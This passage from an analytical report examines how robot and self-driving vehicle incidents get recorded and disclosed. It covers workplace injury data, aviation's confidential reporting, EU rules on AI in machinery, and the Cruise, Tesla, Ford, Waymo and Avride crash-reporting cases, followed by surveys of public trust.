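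The total depends heavily on what counts as a robot. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* reports that researchers at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), where Layne works, had earlier counted 61 deaths over a shorter period, 1992 to 2015. Layne thinks his own count is probably too low because some accounts may not have included his keywords. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* says a standard classification for robot injuries would help investigators find such cases.

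At least 24 of the 41 people died during maintenance. Where the account described the work, the worker had usually come within reach of the machine to clear a jam, clean a sensor or look for a fault. Layne describes one worker who was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started again and crushed him. A "path blocked" error message is therefore incomplete unless it also warns that the robot will move as soon as the path is clear.

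Some robots also keep operating after a serious failure. In 1979, in the first death caused by a robot in the United States, an arm for retrieving parts struck and killed a car worker. The arm kept working, and nobody found him for another 30 minutes.

Less serious injuries are much more common. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims. About 85% involved only medical treatment or at most a week off work. Six workers with permanent total disabilities accounted for nearly half of the $8.3 million in costs. Some of the injuries had little to do with robot errors. A fifth of the claims were for overexertion and similar injuries, such as a strained back from loading parts.

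Annual claims fell by 51% over the period, which the researchers think may partly reflect better safety standards. This is plausible, but they could not calculate claim rates without reliable employee counts, and the claims do not show how many robots were in use. Most very large employers insure themselves, so many of the biggest factories may be missing from the data.

Employers must file a federal severe injury report for any work injury that leads to a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, which mainly severed fingers or fractured heads and torsos, and mobile robots caused 23, which mostly broke legs and feet. AIHA's *OSHA Releases Severe Occupational Injury Report Statistics for 2024* (2026) says that the reports cover only about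 half of American workers. They leave out Michigan, which runs its own safety programme and tied with Ohio for the most deaths in Layne's study.

### What the factory records leave out

The Ohio claims contain only one to three sentences about each accident. In 55% of cases, reviewers could not tell whether the robot was in a cage, and in 33% they could not tell whether it had power. An engineer needs to know both to work out whether a guard failed, someone bypassed it or there had never been one. The claims also lack the sensor readings, the software version and the task the robot was carrying out. Suresh and colleagues suggest recording at least the model number, which would let investigators look for the same fault in other factories.

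More detailed accounts can also create false trends. Layne found that 42% of the accounts of deaths from 1992 to 2004 mentioned maintenance, compared with 73% of those from 2005 to 2017. Maintenance may have become more dangerous, but the increase may also reflect the extra space officials had to describe each death from 2011 onwards.

These records contain little information about the newest robots. Suresh and colleagues published their study in March 2026, but their data end in 2020 and only 64 of the claims involved mobile robots. They classed 76% of the claims as collaborative, but that label describes shared work such as assembly and welding, whether or not the machine was a cobot, an arm designed to work safely beside people. Cobots were not on general sale until late 2008, so many of these injuries must have involved older machines. None of the workplace studies has a separate category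 for humanoid robots, and all of their data end by 2022, so factories that now want to put humanoids next to their staff can't use these records to judge the risk.

### Delivery robots and other service robots

It is unclear whether any authority systematically collects reports of incidents involving delivery robots, cleaning robots and other service robots in public places. Workplace records include some of the injuries these robots cause to staff, but not injuries to customers or pedestrians. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, only 14 of them in the service and construction sectors.

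Sector labels can also be misleading. Of the 158 Ohio claims from the service sector, 98 came from temporary agency workers in factories. An increase in service-sector claims could therefore mean that more factories were hiring agency staff, even if robot use had not grown in workplaces such as hotels and hospitals.

Americans can report injuries from household products to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which publishes many of the reports on SaferProducts.gov. This system suits robot vacuum cleaners better than delivery robots, which may injure people who never bought anything from the company. A town could instead require companies to report incidents as a condition of their delivery robot permits. It should also require them to report how many street crossings their robots make, so that it can calculate the rate of incidents per crossing.

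### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of approach instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots had reason to be wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the collection of reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others, including people who fly drones. NASA's analysts may call the reporter for more information. They remove names and other identifying details before adding reports to a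 public database.

The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation but will normally waive the fine or suspension. To qualify for the waiver, the person must have filed a report within ten days, must not have broken the rule deliberately, and must have had no violation in the previous five years.

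The case for keeping names confidential is that people who make a mistake often know things no instrument recorded, such as which instruction they misread, and are more likely to tell the truth if they won't lose their jobs over it. The case for publishing names is that passengers can't avoid an unsafe operator they can't identify, and a regulator can't recall a fleet without knowing whose it is.

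In aviation, airlines must report accidents, and investigators publish their findings with the airline's name, but near misses can be reported to NASA in confidence. American rules for small commercial drones are similar. An operator must tell the FAA within ten days about a serious injury, a loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to someone else's property. If the drone loses track of its position and lands in an empty field, the operator can report it to NASA instead.

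Robot companies would be harder to keep anonymous than pilots. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but a report about a robotaxi in a city with two fleets could only be about one of two companies. Protecting a company's permit would also be a much bigger concession than protecting one person's licence. I think the system would work better for individuals, such as remote operators and test engineers, who may know about a near miss that their employer would prefer not to report. Crashes should stay in the public files under the company's name.

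### What European law asks for

The European Union regulates AI in robots mainly through product safety laws and the AI Act, which sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems. The Digital Omnibus amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026, changed how these laws interact.

| Robot | Main rules for its AI | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Factory arms, warehouse vehicles and other machinery | Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027, with further AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
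| Surgical robots and other medical devices | Medical device law, plus the AI Act if the system is high-risk | AI Act duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Cars and many drones | Vehicle and aviation laws | Most AI Act duties do not apply directly |

The Machinery Regulation has special requirements for "self-evolving" control systems, whose behaviour can change through learning. Such a system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. If safety depends on software, the machine must record data about its safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year. An independent body must also assess any safety function that uses self-evolving machine learning.

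Makers of other machines must still log each version of safety software installed after sale and keep that record for five years from the installation. If the delivery robot counted as machinery, this log could show which version contained the half-second rule for deleting lost vehicles. But a programmer wrote that rule by hand, and if no other part of the control system learned either, the duty to record the robot's decisions would not apply.

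A national authority can request the logs only to check whether the machine complies with the regulation, and the regulation does not give an injured worker the right to request them.

The AI Act goes further for high-risk systems. They must log events automatically, and their makers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, how the maker measured this, and which known circumstances could make it less accurate. For a robot, this would be close to a compulsory confidence report, though it would describe the product as a whole rather than its next action. Makers must report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, normally within 15 days of learning about them, or within ten days if someone has died.

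These duties will apply directly to fewer robots than lawmakers first planned. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where the technical duties for high-risk systems do not apply directly. The European Commission must write the relevant requirements into the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's trade association, welcomed the change in *AI omnibus* (2026) and claimed it would save a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in its first year. The association was disappointed that makers of medical devices still faced both sets of rules.

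Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that workers can die if the AI meant to protect them fails. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation, notes that lawmakers meant to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but that the result depends on what the Commission writes.

I would look first at whether the new requirements include incident reports. The Commission could copy the rules on logs and accuracy into the Machinery Regulation but leave out the duty to report serious incidents, which is in a separate part of the AI Act. Manufacturers would still have to warn authorities if they believed a machine was dangerous, but they could decide that an accident was the worker's fault and report nothing. The AI Act also leaves reports of injuries from medical devices to medical device law. The AI Act's incident reports may therefore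 include very few of the people robots physically injure.

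## Investigations where crash information came late

A company can report a crash on time but leave out the worst part, or report it late because it did not know about it. Readers can seldom detect either problem from crash files, but investigators sometimes can by comparing a company's report with its videos and vehicle data. In three recent American cases, information about crashes stayed inside the company, stayed in the regulator's files, or took weeks to reach the company. In two others, the companies' reports led to federal investigations within days or months.

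### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her more than 20 feet.

Cruise later explained that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car had also failed to detect the pedestrian underneath it. In engineering terms, this incorrect assessment of the crash was the error, and the dragging was the failure that followed. Because Cruise called the first impact unavoidable, a regulator most needed to know about the dragging.

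The table shows what Cruise gave NHTSA, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

| When | What Cruise provided | Did it include the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Morning of 3 October | Spoken summary in a video call | No |
| Same call | Video of the crash | Yes, but technical trouble stopped that part from playing |
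| Afternoon of 3 October | Written one-day report | No |
| Also 3 October | Copy of the video | Yes |
| 12 October | Written ten-day report | No |

Cruise had the recording by the morning after the crash, and NHTSA had a copy by the end of that day. The written report had to cover both the crash and what happened after it, but Cruise twice reported that the taxi ran over a pedestrian without reporting that it then dragged her.

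California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said it had learned about the dragging from another agency because Cruise had shown it the video only up to the first stop. Cruise said it had played the whole video. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Most of the public learned about the dragging only then, 22 days after it happened.

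During those three weeks, Cruise's driverless cars kept carrying passengers while running software that could have repeated the mistake. There is no public record of a second dragging, so the delay may have injured nobody, but it exposed people to a risk that the DMV might have stopped sooner. In November, Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars.

Cruise had by then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. The firm reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to show the video without explaining it. *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) reports that the firm also described executives as adversarial towards regulators, and that GM blamed poor leadership. However, the firm found no intentional deception, according to *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

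Ten months later, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had given NHTSA a false record with the intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation. This admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding. The lawyers may have been thinking mainly of the meetings, while the criminal charge concerned the written record. Cruise was also paying the law firm, which is a reason to give the firm's finding less weight. But a company may sign an admission partly to avoid a trial.

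NHTSA had already fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for the incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. The agency also required a plan for complying with the crash-reporting order, according to CarPro. The criminal case added a $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement that required Cruise to run a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. Cruise offered the California Public Utilities Commission a settlement in January 2024, and the state penalty was $112,500.

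GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. The crash was therefore probably not the only reason, but Cruise had never resumed driverless rides after the suspension.

### Tesla's 17 accounts

Tesla gave NHTSA a narrative of each of its robotaxi crashes but withheld them all from the public, claiming that they were confidential business information. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* says that no other operator of automated driving systems had redacted its narratives completely. Tesla released all 17 narratives in May 2026, ten months after the earliest crashes.

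The crashes happened between July 2025 and March 2026 at an average speed of 5.9 mph, according to EVWire, which reprinted the narratives. In several, a scooter, bus, pedicab or other vehicle ran into a stationary Tesla. At least twice, a robotaxi clipped another vehicle with its mirror. Others involved parking or construction zones, and none caused a major injury. Electrek concluded that the automated system was not to blame for most of the crashes but a few were concerning.

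Two crashes happened while a remote operator was driving. In January 2026, the safety monitor in a stopped robotaxi asked for help with navigation. The operator took over and drove into a barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, according to the report quoted in *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators*. In the other crash, the operator drove up a kerb and hit a metal fence.

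These two accounts matter for any robot that asks a person for help when it is unsure. The software may have been right to stop, but the remote driver's help made things worse. Someone who saw only the public fields would have known that a Tesla robotaxi had hit a fixed object and would probably have blamed the software. Two cases among 17 are too few to show precisely how often remote driving is involved, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 36%.

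The only reason Tesla gave for withholding the narratives was that they were "confidential business information." A competitor seems unlikely to learn much from an account of a clipped mirror. Confidentiality is easier to justify for the remote-driving accounts, since they reveal something about how the service rescues a stuck car. But passengers have good reason to want to know that someone elsewhere may be driving.

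Withholding the crash narratives may have hurt Tesla too. While they were hidden, journalists calculated that its robotaxis crashed about four times as often as human drivers, and readers could not tell how many of the robotaxis were stationary when they crashed. By the time Tesla released the narratives, many people had probably formed an opinion. Tesla also wrote the narratives itself, so they were not independent evidence of who was at fault.

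The release covered only robotaxis. In September 2026, Tesla was reportedly still redacting narratives of the far more numerous crashes involving its Level 2 driver assistance.

### Two crashes that Ford did not know about

A company can also report a crash late because nobody told it the crash had happened. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot order a recall, found that this happened after two fatal crashes. Both involved Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel in some conditions.

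NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that on 24 February 2024, one of the Fords hit a stationary car on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph and killed that car's driver. On 3 March, another hit two stationary cars in a work zone in Philadelphia at about 72 mph and killed both cars' drivers. The recorders showed no braking or steering by either Ford or its driver before impact.

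Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks after it happened, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month after it happened, when NTSB investigators asked for details. Ford informed NHTSA once it knew, as the federal order requires.

Ford did not know about either crash when it happened. The second came only eight days after the first, so an immediate alert from San Antonio would have given Ford about a week's warning. That would probably have been too little time to redesign the system, though Ford might have warned owners.

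It could also have given them a specific warning. The San Antonio driver had been distracted by the car's touchscreen, and brief glances at the road reset the timer for BlueCruise's distraction alert. The Philadelphia driver was impaired and speeding, and had probably been using her phone. The NTSB found that the driver-monitoring camera could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it.

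Ford's cars could transmit data, but the company had not designed its data programmes to find reportable crashes, and the programmes did not report airbag deployments to Ford. After the Philadelphia crash, the car's emergency system called 911, but the crash data that reached Ford did not show whether BlueCruise was on. In San Antonio, the car's emergency system did not make a call, probably because nobody had switched on the feature.

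Some evidence was missing for reasons unrelated to the delay. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module did not record the crash. Ford suggested that the car had lost electrical power, but police footage showed its hazard lights flashing afterwards, and the NTSB could not determine why the module failed to record. In Philadelphia, the module kept only two seconds of data from before the impact. Even when the recorder worked, investigators needed Ford's help and a special tool to read some of the data. Without them, neither the NTSB nor the local police could have confirmed that BlueCruise was on.

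The NTSB suspects that many other crashes go unreported. By December 2025, Tesla had submitted 2,439 reports on Level 2 crashes, about 85% of the national total, while Ford had submitted 35. Tesla learned of 83% of its crashes from data its cars transmitted. At most two of Ford's reports came from such data.

Better detection can't explain the whole difference in report counts. If we remove every Tesla report that came from transmitted data, about 415 remain, which is still four times as many as any other carmaker submitted. The size of Tesla's fleet may account for some of the remaining difference.

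The NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes. NHTSA has been slow to act on similar advice. In 2017, the NTSB asked it to set a standard format for data on automated systems and to require manufacturers to report crashes and the miles driven with these systems on. By 2020, the NTSB had classified NHTSA's response as unacceptable. NHTSA later planned to consider adding automation data to the requirements for crash recorders, but dropped the plan.

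### Waymo's call on the same day

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road from behind a large vehicle. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance to take her to hospital. A remote Waymo employee called 911.

Waymo voluntarily told NHTSA about the crash on the day it happened. It filed the required report on 28 January, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened a federal investigation on the same date. Because the car had struck a pedestrian, Waymo had five days to file, and it filed on the fifth. The public could also read about the crash sooner than the rules required. A Waymo spokesperson told Semafor that the company had given details to a local journalist on the day it informed NHTSA.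 Waymo published its own account, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), on 28 January, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

Publishing early allowed Waymo to frame the event. In its account, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the girl. Waymo's model predicts that an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

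If the model is right, this comparison shows how well the car reacted, but not whether it should have been going more slowly near a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is investigating that, along with what the car did after the impact.

A rough calculation suggests that the initial speed may have mattered a great deal. If a car brakes equally hard over the same distance, the square of its speed falls by the same amount, whatever its initial speed. Here the fall was 17² − 6² = 253, so a car starting at 15.9 mph, the square root of 253, would have stopped just as it reached her. The crash happened on a stretch with a 25-mph limit, about 40 feet beyond a 15-mph school zone. At 15 mph, the car might have stopped in time. This assumes that braking began at the same place and that Waymo's figure for the impact speed is right.

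NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account released on 3 March, confirms the 17 mph figure but gives neither an impact speed nor a probable cause. NHTSA also asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had passed through a school zone, which would help put one collision in proportion. The space below that question is blank in the public copy of Waymo's answers.

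Waymo drew criticism despite its prompt disclosure. The Teamsters union called on California to suspend the company's permit indefinitely, according to Newton's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*. The union also alleged that Waymo's cars were still illegally passing stopped school buses despite earlier recalls. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over the school bus violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

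The Santa Monica account was relatively easy for Waymo to volunteer because the company could argue that the car had done better than a person would have. This one case does not show how quickly Waymo discloses errors that make it look worse.

### Avride's crashes and recall

Avride, a smaller developer, began offering rides to the public on Uber's app in Dallas in December 2025, with an employee in the driver's seat. On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride's software because of crash reports the company had filed. NHTSA said in its opening notice, *ODI Resume* (2026), that it had reviewed videos of each crash. Some cars changed lanes into other vehicles, while others failed to slow for traffic or hit objects partly blocking the lane. One person allegedly suffered a minor injury.

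The notice counts 16 crashes in a fleet of about 200 cars. Avride's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) refers to 21 incidents, and neither document explains the difference. Both also omit the dates Avride filed its crash reports, so they can't show that each report was prompt. They do show that NHTSA had enough evidence to open an investigation within about five months of the first incidents.

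NHTSA asked Avride for more information on 26 June. Avride then reviewed the incidents as a group, along with near misses and times when a person had taken over from the software. On 13 August its safety team identified a defect in how the cars moved into other lanes. Six days later Avride filed a recall of 223 vehicles.

Avride says the software could make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence". The employee in the driver's seat might then have too little warning to prevent a crash. A confidence display could have made this worse by reassuring the employee just before the mistake.

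Avride's main repair was a series of updates that it began releasing in January and finished installing by 27 April, nine days before NHTSA opened its investigation. If the updates worked as Avride says, they had removed most of the danger before the recall. Avride also added a collision warning for its employees, which it was still installing in August.

The investigation's clearest benefit was making Avride examine the crashes as a group. Avride says it had already changed the behaviour but did not identify the defect behind it until it answered NHTSA's questions. The recall also gave the public and other developers a description of what had gone wrong. Some of Avride's evidence, such as the near misses, would not have appeared in crash reports.

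### What the timing changed

The harm from late information depended on who lacked it. Ford could not investigate crashes it did not know about, while Cruise's engineers had the video from the start. NHTSA could read Tesla's crash narratives before the public could, so the redactions did little to hinder a federal investigation but kept passengers from judging the service for themselves. In San Francisco, Cruise's silence left other pedestrians most at risk, because they still had to use the streets even if they avoided its taxis.

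The Cruise and Waymo crashes differed too much in severity to show whether regulators treat companies more leniently for reporting honestly. Cruise's car dragged a seriously injured woman, while the girl hit by Waymo's car in Santa Monica walked to the kerb. Regulators would probably have treated Cruise more severely than Waymo even if Cruise had described the dragging on the first morning. The DMV cited both the danger of the cars and misrepresentation by the company when it suspended Cruise's permits, so it is unclear how it would have responded to either alone.

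The two federal fines and the state penalty for false or incomplete reporting total about $2.1 million, a tiny fraction of what GM spent on Cruise. A company that considered only the fines might decide that hiding a crash was worth the risk. Losing permission to operate is a much stronger deterrent, but nobody can say how much of that loss Cruise would have avoided by telling the truth.

These cases are also a poor guide to how often companies hide or miss crashes, because each one eventually became public. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash because its staff happened to read a forum post about it, and of the Philadelphia one because the NTSB chose to investigate. If no one posts about a crash and no investigator asks about it, the company and the regulator may never learn of it.

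## Surveys and interviews on what people want to know

Consumer Reports' *American Experiences Survey* (2026) asked 2,228 US adults whether companies should have to tell regulators when their self-driving cars are in "collisions or other incidents that could put people's safety at risk". Most (89%) said yes, 3% said no and 8% were unsure. The research organisation NORC conducted the interviews between 9 and 19 January 2026, and the margin of error is about 2.5 points.

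A large majority therefore wants crash reports to exist. There is much less evidence on whether people would read them, or whether reading them would change anyone's trust in the cars.

### Support for compulsory reports

The question was easy to say yes to because it mentioned a danger but no drawbacks, such as extra work or lost trade secrets. Respondents had also just read that one company's robotaxis had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, at least 20 times within a year. When Consumer Reports asked what should happen to a company whose robotaxis repeatedly break such a law, 52% wanted to stop it from operating until it proved it had solved the problem. Reading about the school bus violations first probably raised support for reporting, but the effect would have to be 39 points to erase the majority.

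The 89% may also have little to do with robots, because Americans seem to favour almost any duty to disclose a danger. In the March edition of the survey, Consumer Reports asked 2,212 adults whether food makers should have to test regularly for toxic elements and publish the results. For protein powders, 86% said yes, and for infant formula, 90% did.

Consumer Reports has an interest in the result, since it cited the 89% figure to NHTSA when it argued for renewing the crash-reporting order. But it published its questions in full and in order, so anyone can see how the question was introduced.

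The March survey also asked about the video and sensor data that an automated vehicle records in a collision. This time respondents first read that safety experts think sharing such data can prevent similar incidents, while companies want to protect proprietary information. This wording is fairer, though "safety experts" probably sound more persuasive than "companies".

| Should the company have to share the data? | With safety officials and police | With the general public |
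|---|---|---|
| Yes, all of it | 59% | 33% |
| Yes, if it exposes nobody's personal information | 34% | 43% |
| No | 3% | 14% |
| Unsure | 4% | 9% |

Most people who hesitated about publishing everything wanted to protect privacy, and only 14% opposed publication altogether. Raw video can show faces and number plates. Written crash narratives expose much less, so opposition to publishing them would presumably be lower.

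The school-bus answers show why a company might prefer not to disclose its cars' violations. If honestly reporting 20 violations makes half the public want the cars off the road, the company has little reason to look for more.

### Who would read them

The January survey happens to include a useful comparison from another industry. American internet providers must show shoppers a label with the speeds, monthly costs and fees of each plan. Of 547 people who had shopped for broadband since April 2024, 30% remembered seeing a label, 29% said they had not seen one, and 41% were unsure. Yet 98% of those who had not seen a label thought that one would help them choose. (Some of them may have shopped before October 2024, when the rule covered all providers.)

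People can sincerely want information and still never look at it, but about three quarters of those who remembered a label had found it helpful. Few passengers will search NHTSA's files before taking a robotaxi, so the app could similarly show a crash rate before they confirm a ride.

*Trust Me?* (McGarry, 2021) describes a workshop for Britain's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme at which a writer of on-screen text said that "nobody reads the terms and conditions". The writer expected many people to accept a drone that delivered within an hour and took all their data, and to ask who was to blame only after it had crashed into their car.

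Most people will therefore depend on journalists, insurers and officials to read crash reports for them. The reader of Winfield's blog who compared robots to food thought this was enough, because people assume that the right agencies are checking. But many people seem to doubt that. In March 2026, only 38% of Americans were very or somewhat confident that the US food supply was safe and uncontaminated, down from 49% in August 2022. In the same survey, 69% agreed that the federal government favours corporate interests over consumers. People who distrust the regulator have good reason to want others to read the reports too.

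### Willingness to ride

CollisionWeek's *AAA Reports Fear of Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (2025) describes a poll by AAA, a motoring organisation, in which 13% of American drivers said they would trust riding in a driverless car, up from 9% a year earlier. Six in ten said they were afraid to ride in one.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety has surveyed about 2,000 U.S. drivers every year since 2019 on their attitudes to automation. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that trust in Level 4 and Level 5 systems to prevent crashes declined over the period, while trust in Level 2 driver assistance rose. Drivers also became less comfortable with the idea of a fully automated robotaxi and more comfortable with a fully automated train. In 2025, 80.6% were very or extremely concerned about malfunctions in a car that drives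 itself anywhere, compared with 47.2% for Level 2.

The foundation asked 316 drivers at both the start and the end of the period which level of automation they would be most comfortable owning. Based on the foundation's percentages, 111 moved to a lower level, 74 moved to a higher one and 131 chose the same level both times. These drivers are not a representative sample. The main analysis covers only people with a driving licence, so it leaves out people who cannot drive, who might gain the most from a robotaxi and might judge its risks differently.

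Outside the United States, *L3 Pilot Global User Acceptance Survey* (Kessel, 2021) reports answers from 27,970 drivers in 17 countries between 2019 and early 2021. It found that 57% intended to use a Level 3 car, which drives itself in some conditions but can prompt the driver to take over. This is much more favourable than AAA's 13%, but a Level 3 car keeps a driver in the seat. Hardly anyone could buy one at the time, so respondents were predicting how they would feel about a product they had never tried.

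*Research finds UK drivers draw a firm line between assistance and autonomy* (Awan, 2026) reports a newer European survey in which drivers often used AI-based assistance but were reluctant to hand over full control. British drivers were the most sceptical. The results warrant caution because the Chinese carmaker Xpeng commissioned the survey. But AAA's foundation, which does not sell cars, found the same preference for assistance, so Xpeng's sponsorship probably does not explain it.

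### What a publicised crash does to trust

The AAA Foundation suspects that news coverage of robotaxis passing school buses, driving through police scenes and making illegal U-turns has shaped public opinion. This is plausible, but the foundation surveys people only once a year, in July or August, so it cannot separate the effect of one crash from that of other events between surveys. AAA's 9% and 13% figures both date from after the Cruise crash, so they do not measure its effect on trust either.

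To isolate the effect of a crash, researchers would have to question the same people shortly before and after it, both in the city where it happened and in a similar one. Even with planning, this depends partly on luck, because researchers can't predict when or where a crash will happen.

### Whether information changes trust

The market research firm JD Power (2026) surveyed 2,898 American vehicle owners in April. Pavlov reports in *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* that 58% could correctly define full automation, up from 43% two years earlier, but the firm's confidence index had not changed. This is weak evidence that information leaves trust unchanged, since people can know what a driverless car is without knowing how often it crashes.

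A survey experiment would be more convincing. L3Pilot, the European project behind the 17-country survey, did this by giving one group of respondents information about what Level 3 cars can and cannot do. But even a clear effect on trust would not show how people respond to one company's record of errors, because a general description of the technology doesn't include one.

A better design would randomly assign respondents to read the crash record of either a safe company or a dangerous one, then ask whether they would ride with it. If openness works, people who read the safe company's record should be more willing to ride. A general rise in trust would be a bad sign, because it would mean people also trusted the dangerous company more. If 13% of one group and 18% of the other were willing to ride, a survey with about 820 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.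 Consumer Reports' monthly survey is already large enough.

### Stated trust and actual use

Robotaxis have spread despite low trust. In a 2025 AAA survey, six in ten drivers said they were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. Waymo's total driverless mileage more than doubled between January and September of that year, although mileage is an imperfect measure of use because it includes trips to collect passengers.

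The poll and the mileage are consistent. The United States has roughly 240 million licensed drivers, so the 13% who trust self-driving cars number about 31 million. If 3,000 robotaxis each give 20 rides a day, they provide only 60,000 rides in total. A company can fill its cars for years with people who already trust them, so rising ridership does not mean that most people now do. It also does not measure acceptance among people who share the road with the cars without having chosen to.

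JD Power's figures on driverless lorries show how much a person's view can depend on that position. Comfort with goods arriving by self-driving commercial vehicle scored 46 points, the highest of the seven attributes in the index. But only 16% of vehicle owners were comfortable sharing the road with a fully automated lorry, and 43% believed such lorries were less safe than those with human drivers.

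People say they trust Level 2 driver assistance more each year, yet the AAA Foundation cites several studies in which drivers frequently switched it off or stopped using it. Others misuse it by doing something else while the car steers. Rising trust is a bad sign if it comes from drivers who have stopped watching the road, as the drivers had in the two fatal Ford crashes.

### Lamps for people outside the car

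A pedestrian can learn only what is visible on the vehicle. On 23 October 2026, NHTSA proposed standards for lamps that show when a vehicle is driving itself. A car fitted with them would have four to eight steady cyan lights at least 15 inches above the ground, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026). The lights would come on only when nobody inside has to watch the road. Manufacturers would not have to fit them.

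In support, NHTSA cites an international survey in which more than 80% of drivers wanted a lamp to identify automated vehicles, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). UNECE's *ADS vehicle marker lamps* (2025), which a Japanese expert presented to a United Nations lighting group, lists a survey of drivers in Japan, the United States, Britain and Germany. This may be the same survey, but the description is too brief to be sure.

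An optional lamp only partly meets this wish. The lamp shows that software is driving, but people who see no lamp cannot tell whether a person is driving or the maker chose not to install one.

Other groups want more. The German motoring club ADAC wants lamps visible from all sides, partly because eye contact and hand signals do not work with a car that drives itself. UNECE's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a proposal from September, supports the lamps on the grounds that they would improve social acceptance, help the police enforce traffic rules and let emergency vehicles through. *ADS Marker Lamps*, a paper on Mercedes-Benz's own studies, reports high interest among its customers. Mercedes already uses turquoise lamps, so it has a reason to welcome that result, which also reflects the views of its customers rather than those of the people outside the car whom the lamps are meant to inform.

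The objections concern what people would do with the information. Jack Stilgoe, who led a British project that found public support for labelling, told Space Daily that some developers fear other road users will be confused or take advantage of the cars. One member of the public told NHTSA, in a comment quoted by Land Line, that drivers may cut in front of a marked car because they expect it to yield. An industry paper, UNECE's *Position paper on ADS marker lamps*, also warns of violence against the vehicles, cargo robbery and fake lamps, and says that nobody has demonstrated a net safety benefit on real roads.

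A post by Stanford CIS, the university's internet law centre, shows turquoise lights already in use on vehicles that have no working automated driving system. A pedestrian who had learned what the colour means would wrongly think such a vehicle was driving itself.

Even an accurate marker lamp reports neither confidence nor error, and it does not show bystanders what they need to know, which is whether the robot has seen them. A cyclist who rides in front of a robot because she assumes it has detected her would be no safer for seeing a cyan light, and might be more confident. The lamp would be pointless on a delivery robot, since nobody would think it had a human driver.

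### What professionals ask for

The workshop McGarry describes was held online in 2021, with 22 people meeting for three and a half hours. Sixteen came from universities, five from industry and one from the media. No regulators, certifiers or emergency workers took part, so the group could give only a second-hand account of what officials want.

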